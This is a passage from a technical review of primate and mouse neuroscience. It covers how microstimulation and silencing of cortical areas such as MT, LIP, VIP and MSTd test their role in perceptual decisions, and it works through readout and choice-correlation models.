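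In the main experiment, MT stimulation produced averaging at every angle, including the large angles at which the monkeys in Nichols and Newsome's 2002 study had made winner-take-all choices. Ruff and colleagues suspect that their reward scheme encouraged the monkeys to combine sources of information. When they stopped scaling the rewards in some sessions, winner-take-all choices occasionally appeared at angles above 150 degrees. How the brain reads MT seems to depend partly on how the task rewards choices.

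The evidence supports a weaker claim than the causal link Ruff and colleagues describe between the arrangement of information in an area and the area's function. Their network predicted a qualitative difference that few people would have guessed from the recordings, and the monkeys showed it. But MT and dlPFC differ in much more than the angle between two signals, and nobody changed that angle alone. For example, dlPFC is nearer to the choice. The network's last step picks the direction with the highest expected reward, so perturbing the second module can add a rival peak just before that step. That alone could produce either-or choices, however the signals are arranged. A stronger test would compare two areas at a similar distance from the choice, or the same area before and after training that alters how it combines the signals.

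### What one electrode leaves open

In all of these stimulation experiments, the tissue near the electrode determined the direction of the perturbation. The behavioral result at each site is a single number, r·p, which can be the same for very different readouts. Suppose two neurons in one column receive the same boost, so p = (1, 1). Readout directions of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) all give r·p = 2, but in the first the brain uses both neurons equally, in the second it ignores one of them, and in the third it subtracts one from the other. Experimenters cannot distinguish these readouts with an electrode that always drives both neurons equally.

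For the same reason, microstimulation tests the encoding direction far better than it tests a decoder axis. If a decoder gives neighboring neurons opposite weights, as in the earlier two-neuron example, stimulation that raises the activity of both can change behavior while barely changing the decoder's output. The 1990 experiment shows that r overlaps with the broad difference between opposite directions of motion, but not whether the monkey's brain also uses the finer weights that a good decoder would find.

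Experimenters also usually don't know p. The electrical pulses swamp the recording, which makes the neurons' activity during stimulation hard to measure. The current can also trigger inhibition and spread through connections to neurons with similar or different tuning. An electrode can't keep activity in the rest of the population fixed, so when stimulation in dlPFC interacts with reward, it may have changed the motion signal, the reward signal or both.

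Using many electrodes together eases some of these limits. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) studies higher visual areas, where neurons respond to complex objects and a map of the visual field is a poor guide to where to stimulate. The experimenters implanted grids of electrodes in two monkeys and used a computational model of visual cortex to predict how stimulation would change the monkeys' choices. The predictions correlated strongly with the observed changes, although the model tended to overestimate them.

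Barzon, De and colleagues (2026), in *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation*, address p directly. They point out that most methods for controlling cortical activity need either a circuit model too detailed to obtain in a living brain or settings found by trial and error. Their brain–computer interface instead learns from data how stimulation patterns affect the population and controls the population's activity in real time. An experimenter could use such a system to choose a target in population space and check whether the activity reaches it, which one electrode in one column does not allow.

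## Parietal area LIP: stimulation shifts decisions, silencing often does not

MT supplies evidence about motion, which the monkey must then turn into a choice. For years, researchers favored the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex where many neurons fire before eye movements, as the site of this step. Its activity predicts the monkey's choice much better than MT's does, and stimulating it biases the choice slightly. But in the best-known silencing experiment, monkeys judged motion about as well with LIP silenced on one side of the brain as they had before.

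### Activity that rises like a running total

Models like those that fit the MT stimulation results treat the decision as a running total (the decision variable). Noisy readings of the motion (the momentary evidence) add to it until it reaches one of two limits (the bounds). Strong motion drives the total to the correct bound quickly, while weak motion takes longer and gives the noise more chance to carry the total to the wrong bound. These models therefore explain accuracy and reaction time together.

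The firing of LIP neurons changes much like this total. Each neuron responds to a light at a particular place, its response field, and also fires when the monkey intends to look there. In the motion task, experimenters put one of the two answer lights in the response field and the dots outside it. Shadlen and Newsome (1996) described initial recordings with this task in *Motion perception*. The firing rate rises while the motion favors the light in the response field, falls while it favors the other light, and changes faster when the motion is stronger. Just before the monkey looks at the light in the response field, the rate reaches about the same level whatever the motion's strength, as if it had hit a bound. MT neurons, by contrast, jump to a steady rate when the dots start moving and stay there.

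Later recordings suggested that a single neuron may not hold the whole running total of evidence by itself. So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, had monkeys move their eyes in the middle of a decision. The eye movements disrupted the signal in individual neurons, but the active neurons passed the information to neurons that became active afterwards. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) reports on 3,566 LIP neurons in a task with two eye movements. The monkeys looked at a neutral target when they had decided, which removed the dots, and later looked at another target to give their answer. This let the researchers separate signals about when a decision ends from signals about which answer the monkey chose.

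LIP's total could still be a copy of a decision made elsewhere. The activity might also reflect attention to the light or preparation to look at it, and both would grow as the monkey decided.

### Adding activity to LIP

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (2006), Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys, B and S. The monkeys could answer whenever they were ready. On a random half of the trials, a current of 10 to 20 microamperes ran from when the dots appeared until the monkey's eyes began to move.

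Stimulation made the monkeys choose the light in the stimulated neurons' response field more often. The effect was equivalent to adding 2.1% coherence in monkey B and 1.0% in monkey S, far less than in the MT examples from 1990. Reaction times changed more clearly. Choices of the light in the response field got faster at 16 of the 24 sites, and choices of the other light got slower at 23. In monkey B, these changes were equivalent to 4.3% and 7.7% coherence respectively.

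The current could have biased the eye movement without affecting the decision. To check, Hanks and colleagues mixed in trials with a single target and no decision to make. The current never triggered an eye movement on these trials, and it changed reaction times by only about a millisecond.

Hanks and colleagues then compared their data with earlier MT data from the same reaction-time task. Among sites with similar effects on reaction time, MT stimulation shifted choices by the equivalent of 11.1% coherence and LIP stimulation by 1.6%. In the model, MT stimulation has a larger effect because it adds to the momentary evidence, which accumulates for as long as the monkey deliberates, while LIP stimulation only moves the total closer to one bound by a fixed amount.

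A fit to monkey B's data supported this account. MT stimulation acted like 9.3% extra coherence at every moment, with no reliable offset in the total. LIP stimulation acted like an offset in the total equal to 16.9% of the distance to the bound, with no reliable change in the momentary evidence.

The fitted numbers also show why a constant offset affects reaction times more than choices. Let the bounds lie at +A and −A, and suppose the dots have no net motion. If the total starts at z instead of 0, it reaches the upper bound first with probability

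(A + z) / 2A

In the model, an offset of z = 0.169A raises choices of the favored light from 50% to 58%, as about 2.3% coherence would for monkey B. The same offset makes decisions for the favored light about 22 milliseconds faster and decisions for the other light about 18 milliseconds slower. Raising coherence from 0 to 25.6% shortens decisions by 90 milliseconds in the model, or about 3.5 milliseconds per percentage point, so these changes in time correspond to 5 or 6% coherence. The two estimates differ because the offset isn't really a change in motion.

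Hanks and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the effect. Stimulating MT in monkey B had roughly the same effect as adding 10% coherence. Recordings from other monkeys suggested that a 10% change in coherence changes an average MT neuron's firing rate by 5 spikes per second. In monkey B, the firing rate of LIP neurons rose by 27 spikes per second over a decision, from 42 to 69. If the current also added 5 spikes per second in LIP, it would cover 18.5% of the distance to the bound, close to the fitted 16.9%. The prediction was less accurate for monkey S, at 10.5% compared with a fitted 4.7%. Nobody knew how many spikes the current added in either area, so even the close match for monkey B is weak evidence.

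The experiment by Hanks and colleagues shows that current delivered in LIP changes the decision and suggests that it acts on the running total of evidence. They could not rule out that other areas contributed to the effect. The current can trigger spikes that travel backwards along axons arriving in LIP and excite the areas those axons come from, which may include frontal and subcortical areas with similar ramping activity.

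### Silencing MT and LIP in the same monkeys

A decade later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*). They replaced the dots with 19 small striped patches. In each of seven 150-millisecond pulses, a varying number of patches drifted in the same direction, and the monkey reported the net direction over the whole sequence. The pulses varied independently, so the experimenters could estimate how much each one contributed to the choice.

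As in earlier studies, recorded activity correlated more strongly with choice in LIP than in MT. Katz and colleagues measured this correlation with choice probability, the chance that a neuron fired more on a trial when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred option than on a trial with the same stimulus when it chose the other. A value of 0.5 means no relationship. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

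Timing may explain part of the gap. The counting window for LIP ends 100 milliseconds before the eye movement according to the methods section, but falls during the motion according to a figure caption. A late window would include activity from after the monkey had decided, when it was only waiting to move its eyes.

To silence neurons, Katz and colleagues infused muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not axons passing through the tissue. Nearby electrodes confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing, and the researchers estimated that the silenced area had a radius of at least 2.5 millimeters. They then measured the monkeys' sensitivity, which is the slope of the curve relating choices to motion.

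| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Performance recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus outside the part of the visual field that the silenced MT neurons covered, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or inattentive. With LIP silenced, the monkeys showed no bias toward either answer, and they gave the seven pulses about the same weights as before.

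To check that silencing LIP affected behavior, Katz and colleagues ran a free-choice task in every LIP session. Two targets flashed briefly, and after a delay the monkey looked at the remembered position of whichever it chose. Silencing LIP reduced choices of the contralateral target (the one opposite the silenced hemisphere) by 8.88% on average over 34 sessions. In one example session, those choices fell from 56% to 31%. Eye movements to that side also became less accurate. The drug therefore reached tissue that mattered for some behavior. However, sessions with a larger effect on free choices did not show a larger effect on motion judgments.

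Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas had taken over. Accuracy and bias did not drift during the sessions, and the drug's effect did not shrink over successive sessions beyond any change seen in the control sessions. In six more sessions, they placed both answer targets on the contralateral side so that LIP in the other hemisphere could contribute little, but performance still did not clearly change.

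They concluded that LIP's signal does not appear to be critical for the decision and may come from feedback or from long training. They left open the possibility that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the decision without it. LIP activity correlated more strongly with the monkeys' choices than activity in the other area did, even though the monkeys needed LIP less.

Other studies found similar dissociations. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, had rats accumulate evidence from sounds. Silencing a frontal area substantially impaired the rats' decisions, while silencing posterior parietal cortex had little effect, although neurons in both areas track the accumulating evidence. In monkeys, neurons around the intraparietal sulcus respond to the number of objects in view, but *Pharmacological inactivation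 does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) did not find that this area is uniquely needed for judging number.

If a choice signal comes from feedback, some of it should survive when the local neurons stop firing. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) uses this idea in MT and V4, measuring choice signals in the local field potential, a slow voltage that partly reflects input from other areas, before and after silencing local spiking. Any signal that remains cannot depend on those spikes. The method would also suit LIP.

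### Silencing the part that sees the stimulus

Katz and colleagues placed an answer target in the silenced part of the visual field, because experimenters had found the ramping activity with a target placed this way, and they placed the moving patches elsewhere. They therefore tested LIP's role in choosing where to look. They pointed out that nobody had yet silenced the part of LIP that responds to the motion itself.

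Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*, placed either the stimulus or the answer targets in the part of the visual field represented by the silenced neurons. Silencing impaired decisions in both arrangements, but more so when the stimulus was there. This fits other experiments from Freedman's laboratory, summarized in *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025). Monkeys in those experiments sorted directions of motion into arbitrary categories and answered with their hands, and LIP neurons still signaled the category.

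So LIP can matter for a perceptual decision, but the result gives only weak support to the original account. That account concerned neurons whose response fields contain an answer light, and silencing those had the smaller effect. The larger deficit could instead come from impaired attention. LIP helps direct attention, and a monkey that attends poorly to one part of the visual field will judge motion there poorly even if LIP does not add up evidence.

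### A bias that fades within a session

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) returned to the answer targets in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. Shadlen, who had co-authored the stimulation study, led the work. The team suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials.

The researchers first mapped where neurons kept firing while a monkey remembered a target. These neurons covered 6 to 10 millimeters of the sulcus from front to back. They then silenced as much of this region as they could in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they used a virus to give neurons an artificial receptor that lowers their activity when the animal receives the drug clozapine.

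Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The dots always appeared on the same side as the silenced hemisphere, so the intact hemisphere could process them. The other two monkeys saw a target appear on each side and reported which had appeared first. In both tasks, one answer target was on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere.

All four monkeys chose the contralateral target less often in the first 100 trials after silencing. Across sessions that began with a significant bias, they chose correctly on about 60% of trials when the contralateral target was correct, but on 80 to 100% when the other target was correct. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500, although recordings showed that the neurons remained silent. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth, the size of the bias depended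 strongly on the clozapine dose, and the researchers found no trend across sessions.

The monkeys had not fully recovered. When the experimenters offered two of them a piece of fruit on each side of the mouth at the end of some sessions, both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side. Their brains had apparently compensated for the silenced tissue in the trained task but not when choosing fruit.

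Jeurissen and colleagues think this explains the missing effect in 2016. They estimate that they silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues or Zhou and Freedman. They also used much more muscimol, typically 160 micrograms per session, compared with an average of 56 in the 2016 study. Katz and colleagues had found no relationship between dose and effect, but they tested only 40 to 80 micrograms, which provides little evidence about the effect of 160. Jeurissen and colleagues saw no bias in their one session with 64 micrograms, but it was the monkey's fourth session, and by then the bias from a full dose might also have been small.

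Fading alone is a less convincing explanation, because Katz and colleagues tracked accuracy and bias through their sessions and should have seen a large early bias disappear. Compensation would have had to be nearly complete before they began measuring, which is possible if the neurons around a smaller silenced region took over quickly. Their monkeys also worked during the infusion in 13 of the 21 sessions, so their brains could have adjusted gradually as the drug spread. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys watched cartoons until the silencing was well under way. No experiment has tested whether this difference matters.

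The amount of silenced tissue seems a more likely cause of the disagreement than the type of stimulus, though the stimulus may also matter. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the conspicuous moving patches in the 2016 task gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time, in which case LIP would have contributed little. But Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the classic moving dots. Repeating the 2016 task with the larger dose would settle the question.

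### How stimulation can work where silencing fails

Stimulation tests whether changing an area's activity is sufficient to change behavior, while silencing tests whether the behavior needs the area. The two tests can give different results even if the brain gives the area a fixed, nonzero weight.

Suppose two areas carry the same noisy evidence, v. On trials where the correct answer is "right", v has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The brain adds the two signals and chooses "right" if the sum is positive.

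| | Sum | Correct when | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both areas intact | 2v | v > 0 | 84% |
| One area silenced | v | v > 0 | 84% |
| One area pushed down by 1 | 2v − 1 | v > 0.5 | 69% |

Silencing one area halves the sum on every trial but never changes its sign, so no choice changes. The push changes the sign, and therefore the choice, on some trials. The readout direction stays at (1, 1) throughout, and no compensation occurs in this example.

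The example depends on both areas inheriting the same noise. If each added much noise of its own, losing one would reduce accuracy somewhat. The example also depends on zero being a neutral signal, which is doubtful for LIP in one hemisphere. Neurons there fire less as evidence mounts against the contralateral target, so silencing them should have the same effect as strong evidence for the other side. A readout that kept summing the two areas in the same way would then become biased, with little change in sensitivity. Jeurissen and colleagues saw this bias at first, along with inconsistent changes in sensitivity. The bias could fade, or never appear, as Katz and colleagues found, only if the readout changed or gave LIP little weight from the start.

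A halved total would also take longer to reach its bound, but neither silencing study could have detected this delay, because the experimenters controlled how long the monkeys watched and so could not measure decision time. Hanks and colleagues had seen their clearest effects of LIP stimulation in reaction times, while the effect on choices was small enough to miss. They mention that earlier attempts to change motion decisions by stimulating LIP had given inconsistent results, and they credit their success partly to measuring reaction time as well as choice.

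Stimulation and silencing may also have affected different neurons. Some of the 2006 stimulation effect may have come from frontal neurons that the current excited through their axons in LIP, and silencing LIP's own cell bodies would not block that route. If so, the push p in the formula r·p includes neurons outside LIP, and a change in behavior does not show that r has a component inside LIP.

Imaging gives some support to the idea that other areas compensate when LIP is silenced. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reviews two experiments that used muscimol to silence LIP in one hemisphere while a scanner measured activity across the brain. In one, activity rose in several frontal and parietal areas of both hemispheres when monkeys chose the contralateral target despite their bias against it. In the other, the increases were strongest in the frontal eye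 field, which also carries ramping decision signals. The increases could be compensation, but they could also be a side effect of losing LIP's input. Showing that they sustain the choice would require silencing the frontal areas as well.

Compensation also depends on which other neurons carry the same information. When Fetsch and colleagues suppressed a small cluster of MT neurons, the rest of MT remained available and the bias faded. Katz and colleagues silenced a much larger part of MT, and the deficit lasted through the session. Few other areas carry motion signals as good as MT's, but several carry a signal like LIP's.

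Conversely, a deficit after silencing does not prove that the silenced tissue performed the computation. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that a sudden loss of input can disrupt a connected area that performs it instead. In the MT experiment, the recovery when the stimulus moved makes a general disruption unlikely, but it would not exclude a disruption confined to the same part of the visual field.

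Faster silencing leaves less time for such adjustments. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* (2022) used light to silence areas of mouse cortex for part of a trial while the mice compared the number of towers on their left and right. Silencing posterior parietal cortex or any of several other areas changed how much weight the mice gave to the evidence, and the affected period of evidence differed between areas.

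## Decodable signals in areas that can be silenced: heading in area VIP and actions in mouse cortex

The dispute over LIP is partly about how much of the area each team silenced. The neighboring ventral intraparietal area (VIP) presents a similar puzzle. Activity in VIP predicts which way a monkey will say it is traveling, and predicts it better than activity in an area the monkey is known to need for this judgment. Yet the monkey judges its direction just as well when VIP is silenced. Theorists have used this mismatch to estimate how much weight the brain gives VIP, and experimenters have found a related mismatch across much of the mouse cortex.

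### A strong choice correlation and no deficit

An animal can sense its heading, the direction in which it is moving, mainly from head acceleration, which the vestibular organs of the inner ear detect, and from optic flow, the pattern of motion that the passing scene makes on the retina. Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2012), in *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons and Multisensory Heading*, tested both cues with a monkey seated on a motorized platform that carried a screen. Each two-second trial presented real or simulated motion forward and slightly to the left or right, and the monkey then looked at one of two lights to report which. In the vestibular condition, the platform moved and the screen stayed blank. In the visual condition, the platform stayed still while a field of stars streamed past on the screen. A third condition combined the two. The monkey's threshold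 is the smallest deviation from straight ahead that it can judge reliably, usually a few degrees at most.

The parieto-insular vestibular cortex (PIVC) responds to movement of the body but not clearly to optic flow. VIP and the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), which lies near MT, respond to both. *Temporal and spatial properties of vestibular signals for perception of self-motion*, by Liu, Shan and Gu, reports that movement in darkness drives 76% of neurons in PIVC, 64% in MSTd and 49% in VIP. VIP's tuning to the direction of body movement is nevertheless slightly stronger than MSTd's.

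VIP looks even more important in recordings made during the task. Chen, Deangelis and Angelaki (2013), in *Functional specializations of the ventral intraparietal area for multisensory heading discrimination*, found VIP neurons that, like the monkeys, discriminated headings better when visual and vestibular cues were presented together. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, compared 88 VIP neurons with 129 MSTd neurons recorded during such tasks. Single neurons in the two areas discriminated headings about equally well, but VIP neurons had significantly stronger choice correlations in both visual and vestibular conditions.

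In 2016, Chen, Gu and colleagues silenced the areas with muscimol. They closely followed the procedure that Gu and colleagues had used in MSTd, where most experiments involved four injections, two in each hemisphere. The monkeys did the task on the two days before the injections, immediately after them, and about 12 and 36 hours later, by which time the drug had generally worn off.

Zhou and Gu (2022) summarize the effects of silencing three cortical areas in *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception*. Silencing MSTd raised optic flow thresholds severalfold but vestibular thresholds by only about 10% on average. Silencing PIVC made vestibular judgments much worse. Silencing VIP had no significant effect on optic flow or vestibular judgments.

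The VIP recordings and the VIP silencing came from different monkeys, so the mismatch could have come from differences between individuals. To check, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues repeated the experiment in another monkey, aiming the drug at VIP sites where they had already found neurons with strong choice correlations. They got a similar result.

The timing of neural activity also suggests that PIVC supplies the vestibular evidence. Zhou and Gu point out that when a monkey judges its heading from body movement alone, activity in LIP and the frontal eye field ramps up in step with the body's acceleration, which peaks before its speed does. MSTd's vestibular responses mostly follow speed, while PIVC has many neurons that follow acceleration. If LIP and the frontal eye field got their vestibular evidence from MSTd, their activity should rise later than it does.

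### What stimulation adds

Gu and colleagues also stimulated 150 sites in MSTd. In the visual condition, stimulation at 110 of these sites shifted choices toward the site's preferred heading. The average shift was equivalent to changing the heading by 0.89 degrees in one monkey and 1.52 degrees in the other. In the vestibular condition, the average shifts were under 0.1 degrees and not statistically significant.

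MSTd seems to play some part in vestibular judgments despite this result, because silencing it raised vestibular thresholds a little. Gu and colleagues think electrical stimulation was poorly suited to revealing that role. MSTd sites 0.1 millimeters apart have very similar preferences for optic flow (a median correlation of 0.82 between their tuning curves) but only loosely similar preferences for body movement (0.29). Current therefore excites neurons that prefer similar visual headings but more varied vestibular headings, so the push p has a large component along the visual encoding direction and almost none along the vestibular one.

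Visual and vestibular trials came in random order, with the same current at the same site. If the brain had read MSTd with one fixed set of weights, the current should have biased choices in both conditions. The readout direction r must therefore depend on which cue is available, even from one trial to the next.

Yu and Gu (2018) used stimulation to test whether a neuron's choice correlation reveals how the brain reads that neuron's activity. The Institute of Neuroscience's *New Insights into Decoding Mechanisms of Sensory Signals* (2018) describes the work. Monkeys judged the direction of optic flow while the researchers recorded from MT, VIP and the medial superior temporal area (MST), which includes MSTd. The researchers used partial correlation to separate each neuron's response to the motion from activity that correlated with the upcoming choice.

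In some neurons, the two preferences disagreed. For example, a neuron might fire more for leftward motion but, for a given motion, fire more when the monkey was about to answer "right". These neurons make a good test because the two preferences predict opposite effects of stimulation. Extra spikes should produce more "left" answers if the brain treats the neuron's firing as evidence for its preferred motion, and more "right" answers if the choice correlation shows what the neuron contributes.

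Stimulation tended to bias choices toward the preferred motion, and the effects were significant in MST and MT but not in VIP. In MST and MT, then, the encoding direction rather than the choice axis predicted the effect of stimulation.

This test assumes that neighboring neurons share their choice preference as well as their motion preference. If choice preferences were scattered within a cluster, the current would barely shift activity along the choice axis, and choices would follow the motion preference regardless of the readout. The absence of an effect in VIP could also reflect poor clustering, as in MSTd's vestibular condition. But the VIP result is stronger evidence than the MSTd result, because silencing VIP had no effect either.

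### How shared noise produces a choice correlation

A neuron's activity can correlate with choice even if the neuron neither influences the choice nor receives feedback about it. Macke and Nienborg point out in *Choice signals in sensory cortex* that a common input may drive both the neuron and the choice, or that the neuron may be connected to other sensory neurons that influence the choice.

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues put this into a formula. Let r be the readout direction, scaled so that the weighted sum of activity gives the animal's estimate of its heading in degrees. As before, Σ is the noise covariance matrix, and σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron k when the stimulus stays fixed. The choice correlation of neuron k, meaning the correlation between its activity and the animal's estimate, is

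Cₖ = (Σr)ₖ / (σₖ √(rᵀΣr))

The numerator adds up neuron k's covariance with every neuron in the population, each multiplied by that neuron's readout weight. If neuron k has a weight of zero, its own term vanishes but the others remain, so it still correlates with choice if it shares noise with neurons that the brain does use. The square root in the denominator is the standard deviation of the animal's estimate, which is also the animal's threshold, ϑ, if "reliably" means 68% correct.

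The formula becomes much simpler if the brain reads the neurons in the best possible way. In that case r is proportional to Σ⁻¹d, where d is the encoding direction, so Σr is proportional to d and the noise correlations drop out:

Cₖ = ϑ / ϑₖ

Here ϑₖ is the threshold of an observer who sees only neuron k. If the animal's threshold is 2 degrees and the neuron's is 20, the neuron's choice correlation should be 0.1. Experimenters can check this prediction one neuron at a time, without recording the whole population.

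Because the monkeys only answered "left" or "right", Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues converted the recorded choice probabilities into choice correlations, then plotted these against the values predicted for an optimal readout. In the vestibular condition, the slope for MSTd was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.54), which is consistent with an optimal readout. The slope for VIP was 2.37 (1.97 to 3.08), so VIP neurons were more than twice as strongly correlated with choice as they would be under an optimal readout.

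This excess also counts against the simplest feedback explanation, in which VIP merely receives a copy of the decision. VIP would then inherit the animal's sensitivity to heading, and any additional noise in VIP would dilute the heading and choice signals equally, so the slope would be 1. More complicated kinds of feedback remain possible, and *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* cites several experiments that favor feedback as a source of choice signals elsewhere in visual cortex.

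### From choice correlations to the weight of a whole area

Working out the weight of every neuron would require the full noise covariance matrix, which nobody can measure. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore treat each area as a single unit. Suppose that MSTd and VIP each supply an estimate of heading that is right on average, and that the brain combines them using weights a_M and a_V, which add up to 1:

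estimate = a_M × (MSTd's estimate) + a_V × (VIP's estimate)

Let ε_MM and ε_VV be the variances of the two estimates, and ε_MV their covariance, which measures the noise they share. The animal's threshold follows from the usual rule for the variance of a sum:

ϑ² = a_M²ε_MM + 2a_M a_V ε_MV + a_V²ε_VV

The slopes from the previous plot, β_M and β_V, also follow from these quantities:

β_M = (a_M ε_MM + a_V ε_MV) / ϑ²

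β_V = (a_M ε_MV + a_V ε_VV) / ϑ²

Silencing VIP leaves only MSTd's estimate, so the squared threshold becomes ε_MM. It becomes ε_VV when MSTd is silenced instead. These two thresholds and the two slopes are enough to find the four unknowns, which are the two variances, the covariance and the relative weight. The threshold before silencing can then be used as a check.

If the areas share no noise, the solution is simple:

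a_M / a_V = (β_M / β_V) × (ε_VV / ε_MM)

The first factor comes from choice correlations and the second from silencing, so neither kind of experiment gives an area's weight on its own.

### VIP may count for almost nothing

When the researchers allowed for shared noise, they obtained variances of about 5 squared degrees for MSTd and 38 for VIP, with a covariance of 10. They estimated that the brain gives MSTd about 14 times as much weight as VIP.

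Setting VIP's weight to exactly zero shows why this fits the data. The estimate now comes entirely from MSTd, so the threshold is √5, or 2.2 degrees, and silencing VIP can't change it. The slopes are

β_M = 5 / 5 = 1

β_V = 10 / 5 = 2

When MSTd's estimate is off by 1 degree to the right, VIP's is off by an average of 2 degrees in the same direction. A VIP neuron therefore has twice the choice correlation of an equally sensitive MSTd neuron, even though the brain does not use VIP.

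This model needs noise of a particular kind. If a million neurons each added their own noise, averaging them would remove nearly all of it. But cortical neurons get their input from a smaller number of neurons upstream, and some of the noise in that input looks exactly like a change in heading. Every neuron that receives it shifts as if the animal had turned slightly. If d is the change in average activity per degree of heading, this noise adds a term εddᵀ to the covariance matrix, and the variance of the best possible estimate becomes

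1 / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d) + ε

Adding neurons shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change ε. The noise is very hard to detect in pairs of neurons, yet it limits the animal's best possible performance.

VIP could still be useful in this model. Since VIP exaggerates MSTd's errors, the best combination would subtract a little of VIP's estimate, with weights of about 1.22 for MSTd and −0.22 for VIP. This would lower the threshold from 2.2 degrees to just under 2. The decoder used the second neuron in the same way in the two-neuron example. The monkeys' brains apparently don't take full advantage of this, but they lose little, since the estimated readout still extracts about 80% of the available information.

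### Or VIP may count for too much

Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found a second solution, in which the brain relies heavily on VIP. They began with recordings from pairs of neurons within each area, which showed that neurons with similar tuning share more noise, especially in VIP. They extended this pattern to whole populations and assumed that MSTd and VIP share no noise with each other. The fitted variances were 15 for MSTd and 45 for VIP, which makes MSTd's estimate three times as precise by this measure, but MSTd received 0.8 times as much weight as VIP.

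Putting these values into the formula for ϑ gives:

| VIP's share of the total weight | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.56 (normal) | 4.1° |
| 0.25 (the best choice) | 3.4° |
| 0 (VIP silenced) | 3.9° |

Before silencing, the brain gives VIP too much weight, and silencing gives it too little. The two errors happen to impair performance by about the same amount, so silencing hardly changes it. This mechanism differs from those described so far because the area contributes to every decision and there is no backup or recovery. Removing the area's contribution does no harm because that contribution was badly weighted.

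If the solution that gives VIP too much weight is correct, partially silencing VIP should improve the monkey's judgments, because it would bring that weight closer to the best value. In that solution, silencing VIP completely should also make MSTd's choice correlations about 2.2 times as strong. If the solution that gives VIP almost no weight is correct, neither change should be noticeable.

In the second solution, a population's information keeps growing with the number of neurons, but the brain reads only the noisiest patterns of activity, since otherwise the choice correlations would be too small to measure. With 1,000 neurons, the brain would use less than 1% of the available information. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues find this hard to believe, because practice should then keep improving performance for a long time, whereas thresholds in tasks like this usually level off within a few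 weeks.

Yu and Gu's results also favor a weight close to zero for VIP's heading estimate, unless VIP's neurons are too poorly clustered for an electrode to shift that estimate. If more than half of the overall heading estimate came from VIP, current that shifted VIP's estimate should have biased choices strongly. Yu and Gu found no significant effect in VIP, but did find one in MST.

The ratio of 14 to 1 is still only a rough guide, because both solutions predict a larger deficit from silencing MSTd than experimenters found. With the first set of variances, the vestibular threshold should nearly triple, from 2.2 to 6.2 degrees, whereas Zhou and Gu put the measured increase at about 10%. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the drug may have silenced MSTd only partly, or that a third area contributes. PIVC, which the two-area model leaves out, is an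 obvious candidate for vestibular judgments.

They also assume that silencing one area leaves activity in the other unchanged. They checked that their conclusions hold with incomplete silencing and with some kinds of connections between the areas, but did not examine recurrent networks in general. They note that the brain may compensate for silencing, as it seemed to in LIP. These caveats don't affect the basic point that VIP's correlation with choice could come from noise it shares with PIVC, or with any other area that the brain does use.

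### Action signals across the mouse cortex

In monkeys, experimenters choose a few areas to test, but the mouse cortex is small and smooth enough for a scanning laser to silence sites all over its upper surface. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*.

The mice saw striped patterns of varying contrast on the left, the right, both sides or neither. They turned a small wheel to report the side with the higher contrast, and earned a reward for holding it still if no pattern appeared. The option of holding still helps to separate signals about what the mouse sees from signals about whether it is going to move, which usually occur together.

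The researchers imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and recorded from individual neurons with fine probes. Signals about the visual stimulus appeared in visual cortex and in secondary motor cortex, a frontal area involved in preparing movements. Signals about the movement appeared across the whole upper surface, so a decoder could have identified the mouse's action from activity almost anywhere on it.

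The researchers then used light to silence individual sites. This affected which choice the mice made only when the site was in visual or secondary motor cortex, although many other sites carried movement signals. Silencing biased choices more at sites that encoded the visual stimulus more strongly, and it was most effective around the time when the stimulus was easiest to decode.

To relate the recordings to the behavior, Zatka-Haas and colleagues built a model that adds and subtracts activity from visual and secondary motor cortex in the two hemispheres. The model described the mice's choices and predicted the effect of silencing. As with LIP, removing one hemisphere's term should make the animal favor one side. The heading experiments usually silenced both hemispheres, which makes the comparison less precise without biasing it, so the impairment appeared as a higher threshold.

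Zatka-Haas and colleagues conclude that the widespread movement signals reflect processes that play no causal role in the task. Silencing one site at a time can't fully establish this, because a signal present all over the cortex may well be redundant. But visual information was also present in more than one area, and silencing either visual or secondary motor cortex still changed choices, so duplicated information doesn't always protect behavior. These areas seem to have added their contributions instead of serving as backups for each other.

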